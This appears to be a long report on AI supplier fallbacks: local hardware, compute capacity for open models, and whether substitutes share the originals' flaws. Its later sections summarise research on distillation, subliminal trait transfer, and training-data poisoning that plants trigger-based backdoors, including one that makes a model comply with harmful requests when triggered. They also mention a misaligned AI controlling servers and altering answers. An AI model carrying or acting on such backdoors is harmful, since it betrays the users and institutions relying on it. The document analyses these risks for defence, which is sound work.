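A rough check using Deloitte's prices gives a similar answer. Manufacturers sell hundreds of millions of devices with an NPU each year, and the NPU adds a few dollars or tens of dollars to each device's cost. At $10 each, 500 million NPUs would be worth $5 billion, about 2% of the $250 billion to $300 billion that Deloitte expected data centres to spend on chips in 2026. Most NPUs also sit idle for much of the day. The check leaves out graphics processors, which run many of the larger local models, so the true share of capacity could be several times higher, but it would still be small.

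The share may have grown since. *AI's future is being split between device and cloud* (Mitchell, 2026) describes AI companies and hardware makers moving more inference to local devices, companies' own systems and private clouds, but this shows only the direction of the change, not its size. Because use is low today, an organisation that wants a fallback will probably find that most of its computers have no suitable model installed and that few of its staff have ever tried one.

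### What fits on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models as good as the best proprietary ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data include Qwen3 30B, which scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index in late July 2025, between OpenAI's o1 (52, December 2024) and o3-mini (55, January 2025). Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to benchmarks.

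Newer measurements of the same kind are hard to find. The three-month lag that Raschka counted in December 2026 is for a model that needs a server. The best model for a single data-centre card, which has more memory than a gaming card, was already much further behind in September. A lag of one year is a reasonable planning assumption for a gaming card, but it could be too optimistic because frontier models improved quickly in the autumn.

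Scores for small models call for some caution. Intelligibberish (2026), an anonymous blog, recommended Qwen 3.6 27B for coding on a 24 GB card and reported a score of 77.2% on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI measured 75.3% on the same benchmark for GLM-5.2, a far larger model. The smaller model is unlikely to be the better programmer, and its higher score more likely reflects differences in test set-up or tuning to a popular benchmark.

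For tasks with a fixed standard, the lag matters less than what the machine can do now, which has improved a lot. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open model that fits on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 GB. The best model's score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. To fit the latest model on the laptop, users have to store many of its parameters in about two bits each, so the laptop version may score below 47.

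Developers now release models meant for personal computers. Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, which take up about 16 GB at 4.25 bits each. Without an internet connection, it can write code, use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, according to *Meta’s latest AI model wants to live on your PC* (Oberoi, 2026).

Some companies claim much more. Edge0 (2026) announced a 145-billion-parameter model that, by the company's own account, runs on a compatible laptop at over 80 tokens a second, uses at most 29 GB of memory and rivals frontier cloud models. Fitting all the parameters in that memory would leave only 1.6 bits for each, so the software must either round them extremely coarsely or keep part of the model on disk. A hospital could test the model on its own cases before believing that it rivals cloud models.

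An organisation can't count every laptop it owns as a fallback, because the machines that come closest to a server are not ordinary office computers. Ackerman (2026) notes in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* that the best versions of new AI desktops and laptops from Nvidia, AMD and their partners have 128 GB of memory, and that getting anywhere near the performance of frontier models takes specialised or very expensive hardware.

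### Memory, batteries and heat

Phones have tighter limits. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-4B with four-bit parameters, on an iPhone 16 Pro and two larger machines.

| Machine | Correct answers | Power | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 38.0% | 9.5 W | 37 seconds |
| Apple M4 Max desktop | 44.5% | 240 W | 3.5 seconds |
| Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada card | 44.5% | 220 W | 2.5 seconds |

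The phone took ten times as long as the Apple desktop, mainly because it reads memory about nine times more slowly, at 60 GB a second compared with 546 GB. The phone also has only 8 GB of memory, which the model shares with the operating system and every open app. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy to this shortage of memory and to the rounding method used on the phone.

The paper's headline measure, intelligence per watt, divides accuracy by power, and the iPhone scores about seven times as high as the desktop. This is sensible for comparing energy efficiency, but it doesn't account for waiting time. The phone takes 37 seconds to answer, which is too slow for a nurse who needs an answer in five.

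Battery life is a smaller problem than speed for occasional use. Each answer used about 350 joules. A 14 watt-hour phone battery stores about 50,000 joules, enough for about 140 answers if the phone did nothing else. Running the model constantly would drain the battery in an hour and a half. Heat may limit use sooner, since a phone has no fan and has to slow its processor when it gets too hot. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that eight bits per parameter was the practical upper limit for sustained conversation on the iPhone.

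A laptop has a fan and more memory than a phone, but large models use much more power. The success rate and intelligence per watt of gpt-oss-120b imply that the Apple desktop drew about 170 W while running it. At that rate, a 100 watt-hour laptop battery would last about 35 minutes. A laptop would normally draw less power and run the model more slowly, but someone using a large model for a whole shift would still need mains power.

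Because of these limits, some on-device assistants use routing software to send hard requests to a larger model in the cloud and answer the rest locally. Mainelli and Ma expect devices to handle continuous sensing and coordinate agents, while the cloud does the heavy reasoning. In a simulation by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, routing requests with 80% accuracy used 64% less energy than sending them all to one large model.

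But the simulation sent every misrouted query to the large model, so the answers stayed good. If the supplier or the network fails, the assistant can no longer do this, and it also can't handle the hardest requests. It may refuse them, which is inconvenient, or pass them to the small model, which could be dangerous if users don't know that anything has changed. An organisation can find out which happens by disconnecting a device from the network and giving it a normal day's requests. It could also send the hard requests to a server in its own building.

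### What would still work without a network

Small models for a single purpose are the safest to rely on. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is on the phone. Models for recognizing speech, identifying a language or removing names from a document can be similarly small. Desert Ant Labs' *On-device intelligence for every product* advertises all of these as fit for a five-year-old phone, though this is a vendor's claim. A clinic with no connection could still transcribe a consultation if someone had already installed the model and tested it on medical vocabulary and local accents.

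Turning the transcript into a draft note takes a larger model. A 128 GB desktop is probably enough, since it can run gpt-oss-120b, which is already a candidate for that job on a single data-centre card. The main difficulty for a hospital is volume. The 400 doctors in the earlier example need 900 notes in the busiest hour. If each desktop finished one note a minute, the hospital would need 15 desktops for the notes and, at the same pace, another 50 for that hour's 3,000 general requests. A small clinic might need only one. A shared server is the better choice for a large hospital as long as the internal network works, with a few desktops in reserve for the emergency department.

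A good computer should also be able to summarise short documents, draft letters, translate simple instructions and make small repairs to software, with someone checking the results. Medical questions are riskier because a model without a network connection can't look up safety warnings issued after it was trained. A hospital can reduce this problem by keeping a local copy of its drug reference and treatment guidelines for the model to search, and staff would need that copy anyway if the model failed.

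Phones and personal computers alone are not enough for reading very long files, rewriting large programs or investigating an attack across a whole network. This work needs a stronger model, room for long contexts and many steps in a row, so it would have to wait until a server is available or go back to people. A desktop model could answer many customer enquiries, but few customers could send them without a connection.

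## Whether there is enough computing capacity for everyone to switch

A hospital that loses its AI supplier can rent servers from a cloud company, but there wouldn't be enough servers if every customer of the leading proprietary models tried this in the same week. By a rough estimate, the chips outside the proprietary developers' control could take over between a tenth and a half of those models' work. That is probably enough for essential functions, as long as less important users don't take the capacity first. The shortage mostly goes away if the developers' own data centres can run open models, which depends on whether people distrust only the model or also whoever controls the machines.

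### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI measures AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100e.

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The equivalent of about 16 million was running by then if chips start work three months after they are sold, or 12 million if they take six months.

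Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds about a quarter of all the computing capacity sold since 2022, and that three quarters of Google's share consists of TPUs, which it designs itself. The other four companies rely mostly on Nvidia chips.

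Hospitals, banks and other organisations have at most the remaining 29% of the world's capacity on their own premises. The true figure must be much lower, because the 29% also includes Chinese technology companies, SpaceX and specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups many smaller owners under "Other" without a full breakdown, so the on-premises share can't be calculated from its data.

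The companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Capacity used, million H100e (90% interval) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google |
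| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX |

These add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million. Other users already keep most of the remaining chips busy ranking adverts and social media posts, generating images, doing biological research, training smaller language models and serving open ones. Renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more in May 2026 than at the start of the year, which suggests few chips were idle.

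### How much text open models already process

Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues note that this was twice the end-of-March volume of OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API for its own models processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. That is about 46 trillion a day, only slightly more than Fireworks processes.

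Google's API traffic doubled between the first and third quarters. If OpenAI's grew as fast, it is now about 40 trillion tokens a day. Fireworks would have to process about 126 trillion tokens a day, roughly three times its August volume, to handle both companies' API traffic as well as its own. Anthropic's customers would add to that total.

API traffic is also only part of the demand. In autumn 2025, Google was processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, and its API accounted for less than a quarter of that (Google, 2025). AllMind's undated news summary *Google's latest AI numbers are huge* gives a later total of 3.2 quadrillion a month, or about 107 trillion a day. Much of this probably comes from features Google added to products such as its search engine, and people could do without many of those for a few weeks.

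Token counts are a poor measure of how many chips a job needs, because small models use less computing per token and servers can reuse their work on repeated text. The token volumes show that open models are already hosted at large scale, but not how much of the proprietary models' load those hosts could handle.

Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and that DeepSeek overtook Google there in weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. But these figures cover only requests that pass through OpenRouter, and leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they probably use open ones more than most people do.

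### What the rest of the world's chips could absorb

A rough estimate is possible from the chips themselves. It uses figures for the end of 2025, the latest date for which Epoch AI has estimated both the total and the five developers' use, and it depends on these assumptions:

- The five developers spend half their computing on serving users and half on research and training. OpenAI's split was about even in 2025, and the estimate applies it to all five. That makes 3.1 million H100e for serving users.
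- Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks this adds about 25% to those two developers' computing, or 0.7 million H100e. The total proprietary load is then 3.8 million.
- Everyone else has what is left of the 16 million, which is 9.2 million H100e.
- Within a week, the owners of those chips free up 10% to 20% of them by postponing other work.
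- An open model needs as much computing for a job as the proprietary model did.

The share of the load that outside chips could absorb is then:

share = outside capacity × part freed / proprietary load

With 10% freed, that is 9.2 × 0.1 / 3.8, or 24%. With 20% freed, it is 48%.

The fraction of computing capacity that owners would free up is a guess. They could pause a training run in minutes, but many chips are on long leases, and a company that depends on targeted advertising won't readily give up the machines that run it. The other assumptions may also be too generous. If only 12 million H100e were running, the outside capacity would fall to 5.2 million and the shares to between 14% and 27%. If the open model needed twice as much computing for each job, the shares would halve. A factor of two is not extreme, since GLM 5.3 processed 46 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra in one test of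 data analysis.

The estimate overstates how much older chips could contribute. H100e measures only arithmetic capacity, but memory limits are the reason K3 needs 32 H100s but only eight B300s. By the end of 2025, most of OpenAI's capacity already came from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B300. Outside owners who still have mainly H100s would serve fewer people than their share of the world's H100e suggests.

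Losing a single supplier would be much easier to absorb. Anthropic's share of the load is about 0.9 million H100e, which is what the outside owners would free up at 10%. Many of its customers would go to OpenAI or Google, and those companies could move chips from research to serving them. OpenAI's failure would be harder to cover, because ChatGPT received half of the prompts that Americans sent to seven leading assistants in June 2026, according to Comscore figures that Rijo cites. Comscore did not publish its sample size.

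Outside capacity is probably becoming less adequate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At the end of 2025 the two companies together used about 18% of running capacity. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, their share starts at 20%, their capacity quadruples every year and the world's triples, so they would use about 80% of the total within five years.

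### If only essential work continues

Even if there is too little capacity for everyone to switch, there may still be enough for essential users such as hospitals. If a tenth of the proprietary load is essential, it would require 0.38 million H100e, or 4% of the outside capacity. The owners would then have to free up less than half the amount assumed in even the lower estimate. If a quarter of the load is essential, they would need to free up about 10% of their capacity.

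Nobody seems to have measured the essential share, but hospitals give a sense of scale. Epic's records software is used in 2,784 American hospitals. If each had two servers with eight B300s each, which seemed sensible for a hospital with 400 doctors, they would need about 44,500 cards. A B300 counts for about 2.3 H100e, so the total would be roughly 100,000 H100e, or 1% of the outside capacity. This is probably too high, since many of those hospitals have fewer than 400 doctors.

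Smaller models would let the same hardware serve more users. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion parameters for each token, compared with K3's 104 billion, so it needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic per token. If gpt-oss-120b can draft clinical notes well enough, hosts could reserve K3 for work that needs the larger model.

The harder problem is reserving the chips for essential work. A cloud company knows which customer is paying but often not what the requests are for, so it may be unable to separate a large hospital group's essential work from its advertising copy. A government could order cloud companies to put hospitals, banks and utilities first. But if nobody had already drawn up a list of essential customers, much of the week could be spent arguing about whom to include.

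### Which data centres people can still trust

If people distrust only the proprietary model, the data centres that ran it are the best place to run the open-weight substitute. This could happen if researchers found a dangerous flaw in the model, or if a government banned it but did not object to its developer. The chips that had served the proprietary model would be enough for all the work if the substitute needed no more computing per job. The developers could roughly double that capacity by pausing their research and training.

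Loading an open model takes little time, but getting it to run well on unfamiliar chips could take much longer. K3's 1.56 TB would take about 21 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. However, the published set-ups for K3 are for Nvidia and AMD cards. Most of Google's capacity is in TPUs, and over 40% of Anthropic's at the end of 2025 was in Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The large clouds already host open models alongside proprietary ones, so their engineers would have some relevant experience.

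Loading an open model onto a server doesn't help if people distrust whoever controls the server. An intruder, a dishonest owner or a misaligned AI system that controls it can read everything that passes through it, change the answers, or switch it off. Even if the open model's weights are sound, a hospital could not tell whether the text it received was what the model had produced.

The remaining capacity depends on how far the distrust extends. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. If the cloud companies were still trustworthy, they could lock the two developers out, wipe the machines and load open models. Those machines, plus the chips on which the clouds already run the developers' models for their own customers, would provide about 3.7 million H100e, nearly the whole proprietary load. The clouds would first have to make sure that nothing harmful had survived the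 wipe, such as in the low-level software that starts each machine.

Google can't be separated from its machines in this way, because it is both the developer and the cloud company. The same is true of Meta and SpaceX, which own most of the chips their AI divisions use. If the software that the large clouds use to manage their data centres were compromised, all their machines would be suspect. Owners outside the five largest hold 29% of the 16 million H100e, or 4.6 million, and about 4 million if SpaceX is also excluded.

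| Where people are willing to run open models | Capacity there, million H100e | Share of the proprietary load it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' usual data centres, with research paused | 6.9 | All |
| Chips that the clouds take back from OpenAI and Anthropic | 3.7 | Nearly all |
| Only chips that did not run the five developers' work | 9.2, with 10–20% freed | 24–48% |
| Only chips outside the five largest owners and SpaceX | 4.0, with 10–20% freed | 11–21% |

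The chips in the bottom row would barely cover an essential tenth of the load. Even that is optimistic for an American hospital, because some of those chips belong to Chinese companies and CoreWeave rents some of the others to OpenAI.

### Why new chips would arrive too late

Cumulative chip sales rose from about 16 million H100e to 20 million in the last quarter of 2025, or about 300,000 a week. If every buyer had given up its deliveries, accumulating enough chips for the whole proprietary load would have taken 12 weeks. The chips would also have needed installing, which CoreWeave said in May 2025 took it about three months, although by the end of the year the time had fallen to weeks.

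Production has grown since, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. But the load has grown too, and buyers have ordered most of the new chips in advance. In November 2026, Epoch AI said demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

Memory is a particular bottleneck, because each B300 needs 288 GB of it. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity (*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, Android Authority, December 2026). A hospital that tried to buy servers during a crisis would compete with phone and computer makers for the other half.

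The shortage also affects personal devices. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025. It also expects shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14% in 2026, then fall again in 2027. The desktops that make the best local fallback have 128 GB of memory, so organisations that want them should probably not wait for prices to fall.

### Who gets served when capacity runs out

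Moonshot AI ran short of computing power in July 2026 even though no proprietary system had failed. It announced Kimi K3 on 17 July and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). Requests in the first 48 hours had brought its chips close to their limit. The company reserved all its available capacity for existing subscribers (TechNode, *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions*, 2026). It planned to reopen subscriptions gradually, and it moved programming to a separate subscription to spread the load more evenly (The Decoder, *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*).

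Moonshot's case is a harsh test of hosting capacity because American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can get, and nobody else could host K3 until Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko interviewed, argues that releasing the weights lets a developer draw on all the computing power that other companies have built. A general switch to open models would spread the load over many hosts, but it would also create far more demand than curiosity about one new model did.

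Other hosts have rationed by price and by type of use. After Moonshot released an earlier model, K2.5, some companies made spending commitments and prepaid guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority, according to a Chinese press report cited in CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, limited peak-hour traffic when demand for its M2.7 model surged in March. It blamed part of the surge on automated batch jobs and shared accounts, and adjusted each account's limit based on its use, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax to limit peak traffic as M2.7 model demand surges* (2026).

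In each case, the customers who did best had an account or a contract before the rush. A hospital that first approached a hosting company during a crisis would wait behind existing customers, however urgent its work. A standing contract with a company that hosts open models would help, provided it guaranteed a set amount of capacity and the hospital knew whose chips the company rented.

Limits like MiniMax's could free up a lot of capacity with little disruption to essential work. In the hospital example, 20 people with coding agents needed more hardware than 1,400 staff who drafted notes and letters. Hosts could keep many more people working by suspending long agent sessions and batch jobs first, though they would have to make exceptions for security teams using agents to investigate what had gone wrong.

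## Whether the substitute shares the flaws of the original

A hospital that drops a proprietary model because of a flaw still has the problem if it switches to an open model with the same flaw. Open models seem to make many of the same mistakes as proprietary ones. Open models probably inherit few hidden traits from proprietary models, but they can have problems of their own, and nobody can yet inspect a model and prove that it has no such problems.

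### The arithmetic of a common cause

The chance that both models have a serious flaw is:

P(both flawed) = P(original flawed) × P(substitute flawed given original flawed)

Suppose the original model and its substitute each have a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both models are flawed is 5% × 5% = 0.25%, or one in 400. If the substitute has a 50% chance of being flawed when the original is, the chance that both are flawed is 5% × 50% = 2.5%, or one in 40. This is ten times as likely, even though each model's own chance of a flaw is still 5%.

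The conditional probability matters most to a hospital. When a hospital needs a fallback because the original turned out to be flawed, the chance that the substitute is flawed too is 50%. The 2.5% figure also factors in the 5% chance that the original is flawed, which no longer applies once the flaw is known.

Choosing a better-made substitute hardly helps if the shared causes of flaws remain. Suppose 47% of the original's flaws come from something that affects both models, and in the other 53% of cases the substitute has an unrelated flaw at the usual rate of 5%. The probability that the substitute is flawed where the original is flawed is then 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.05, or about 50%. Removing every unrelated flaw from the substitute would lower this only to 47%. Choosing a substitute with a different origin would help far more, because it would share fewer causes of flaws with the original.

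Shared flaws matter when the problem comes from what the original model learned or from something else both models depend on. A break-in at the supplier, by contrast, can't alter weights that a hospital has already downloaded.

### Learning from the original's answers

Distillation is the most direct way for a flaw to spread, because the student model learns from the teacher's wrong answers as well as its right ones. The evidence that leading open models learned this way ranges from a mere suggestion to a detailed accusation.

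Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* quotes researchers at the software company Graphistry, who thought that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". The article gives no evidence for this, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that Graphistry had tested the model on 59 security puzzles and it solved 28, level with some proprietary set-ups, but this score doesn't show where the model's skill came from.

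Mowshowitz has somewhat better evidence in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*. GLM-5.2 often identifies itself as Claude and writes in Claude's style, and he would be greatly surprised if Z.ai had not distilled it heavily from Claude Opus. But the internet now contains a lot of text that Claude wrote, and a developer could collect some of it as training data without meaning to. These behaviors suggest that GLM-5.2 learned from Claude's text, but they don't show how Z.ai obtained it.

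Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, but does not name Z.ai. Anthropic attributes over 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, mostly on agent tasks, coding, data analysis and images, and says that details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

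In July, the Trump administration also accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model through distillation, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours export controls against China, and its announcement omits the records outsiders would need to check the claim, but the detail in the announcement still makes the claim fairly credible.

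An organisation that relies on Claude, as Alberta's health service mainly does, should therefore assume that Kimi and GLM models may have learned some of Claude's mistakes. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that GLM-5.2 is close to the worst choice for a second opinion on Claude's work. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often the two models fail on the same tasks.

A distilled model is not an exact copy of the original, though. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly on advanced hacking, and The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain both results. Anthropic's filters block most advanced hacking requests, so a rival distilling Claude could collect many examples of ordinary coding but few of advanced hacking.

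### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A student model can also pick up traits that don't appear anywhere in the teacher's answers. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the experiment works:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
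2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They train a student model on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

A fallback model can inherit malicious behaviour from the model it replaces. If a proprietary model had a hidden harmful tendency, a rival that trained an open model on its answers could pass the tendency on, even after filtering those answers carefully.

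The original explanation was that teacher and student had started from the same weights. The instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. When a student with the same starting weights learns to pick those numbers, its weights move toward the teacher's, and it comes to prefer cats too. In a model with different starting weights, the same numbers would have no particular connection to cats. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

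Newer results make the rule less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small models that differed in known ways. They counted a run as clear transfer if the student preferred the animal more strongly than every student in a control group.

| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in those runs |
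|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models therefore occurred but was usually slight, although the preference rose by 61 points in one extreme run. Results for larger models are similar. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker transfer between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models than within each of them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found none between OLMo and Qwen. A Qwen student named tigers 8.4% of the time before learning from an OLMo teacher with a preference for tigers, and 2.6% of the time afterwards.

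The effect can be fragile even within one model. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The trained model named wolves up to 50% of the time when given the same opening instructions as in training, but only about 13% of the time without instructions, close to its 9% rate before training. They also found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on, though Tang and colleagues did produce it by training all the weights of a much smaller model.

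Two other results are less reassuring. Tang and colleagues cite studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between unrelated models through ordinary filtered text, which resembles what a rival would collect more than lists of numbers do. They also tested a method in which the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, and found that sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. A rival would struggle to use this method on proprietary services, which usually give customers little more than the finished text. But a company could easily use it on its own models, which is a reason for caution about an open model from the same developer as the original.

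On this evidence, a hidden trait in Claude or GPT is unlikely to be strong in a Chinese model with a different base. The risk is higher if the original and the fallback have the same base. For example, a hospital might buy a closed medical assistant that is really a modified Qwen model and keep another version of Qwen as its fallback. The hospital should ask the company that sells the assistant which model it is built on.

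Existing defences work during training, so a hospital with a finished model has to hope that the developer used one. Liu and colleagues reduced the malicious behaviour that a student model picked up, from about 30% of its answers to 6%, with little loss of performance on its main task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that can find a hidden trait even when nobody knows in advance what to look for. The method has been tried on only one fairly small model, and it works only if the trait shows up consistently across tasks, so it might miss one that appears only in special circumstances.

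### Similar training, similar mistakes

Two models can make the same mistakes even if neither learned from the other, because their developers use much of the same public text and similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

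Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A different developer's name is therefore weak evidence that a model has a different origin.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models improve. Good models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure has to subtract that:

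similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues use a refined version that also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, but this example uses the basic version. Suppose the original and the substitute are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Each is then wrong alone on 4.5% of questions, and both are wrong on 5.5%. When the original is wrong, the substitute is therefore also wrong 55% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

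Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that models may make the same mistakes because some questions are hard, just as two students who both fail the hardest question in an exam haven't necessarily copied from each other. When Jo and colleagues accounted for how hard each answer option was, including how tempting the wrong ones were, most of the excess agreement on the same two leaderboards disappeared. For some pairs of models, it turned slightly negative.

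This method's weakness is that it estimates how hard a question is from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, and the blind spot doesn't show up in the results. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which seemed unrelated until the analysis included other companies' models. They conclude that the leaderboard data can't settle which explanation is right.

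For a hospital, both explanations mean that the substitute fails on the same patients as the original, but they call for different remedies. If certain notes are just difficult, a person should check them whichever model wrote them. If the models share a blind spot from their training, a model with different training might avoid it.

Some evidence for shared errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose three forecasters correctly judge that each event has a 70% chance. Each forecaster's error is −0.3 when the event happens and +0.7 when it doesn't, so their errors correlate perfectly even though all three judged the chances correctly.

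Shared errors also make tests of a fallback less reliable. Goel and colleagues found that a model acting as judge gives higher marks to models similar to itself, even after accounting for their accuracy. If a hospital uses its proprietary model to grade the substitute's notes, the grader may accept mistakes that both models make. The hospital should have people do the grading or use cases with known answers.

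Variety across institutions may help less than it seems. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good screening would reject them everywhere. But if one hospital's model misjudges a patient's case, a different model at the next hospital could easily make the same error.

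### Software and data that both models use

Two quite different models can still fail together if they rely on the same software. In Alberta's scribe, a separate model turns speech into text. If it gets the name of a drug wrong, any language model will write a note about the wrong drug. A shared search tool can give both models the same outdated guideline, and a shared agent harness can give them permissions that neither should have.

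An organisation may also have used the original system to build the fallback. Suppose a hospital's programmers use a proprietary coding agent to set up the fallback servers. If the agent later turns out to be untrustworthy, the fallback's software is suspect too, even if its weights are sound. The hospital can reduce this risk by having people review the set-up and by keeping the fallback's passwords away from the agent.

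The download is another weak point, since many organisations get their weights from the same few websites. To check whether someone altered the file on its way, a hospital can compute the file's digital fingerprint and compare it with the one the developer published. This check wouldn't reveal a flaw that was already in the model when the developer released it.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

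An attacker can plant a flaw in a model by slipping documents into its training data, which researchers call poisoning. This may create a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in a small number of documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

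In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with such requests only when the trigger was present. Further training on clean text only slowly weakened one of their other backdoors.

The results show that a huge training set is not much protection in itself. But these models are tiny compared with Kimi K3, and producing gibberish is much simpler than a behaviour such as recommending a slightly wrong dose for certain patients. The results therefore don't show that 250 documents could compromise a leading model so precisely.

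Poisoned training data can affect both the original model and its substitute, because developers take much of their training text from the public web and could collect the same poisoned pages. By contrast, if an open model's developer planted a backdoor, it would affect only that model and others derived from it.

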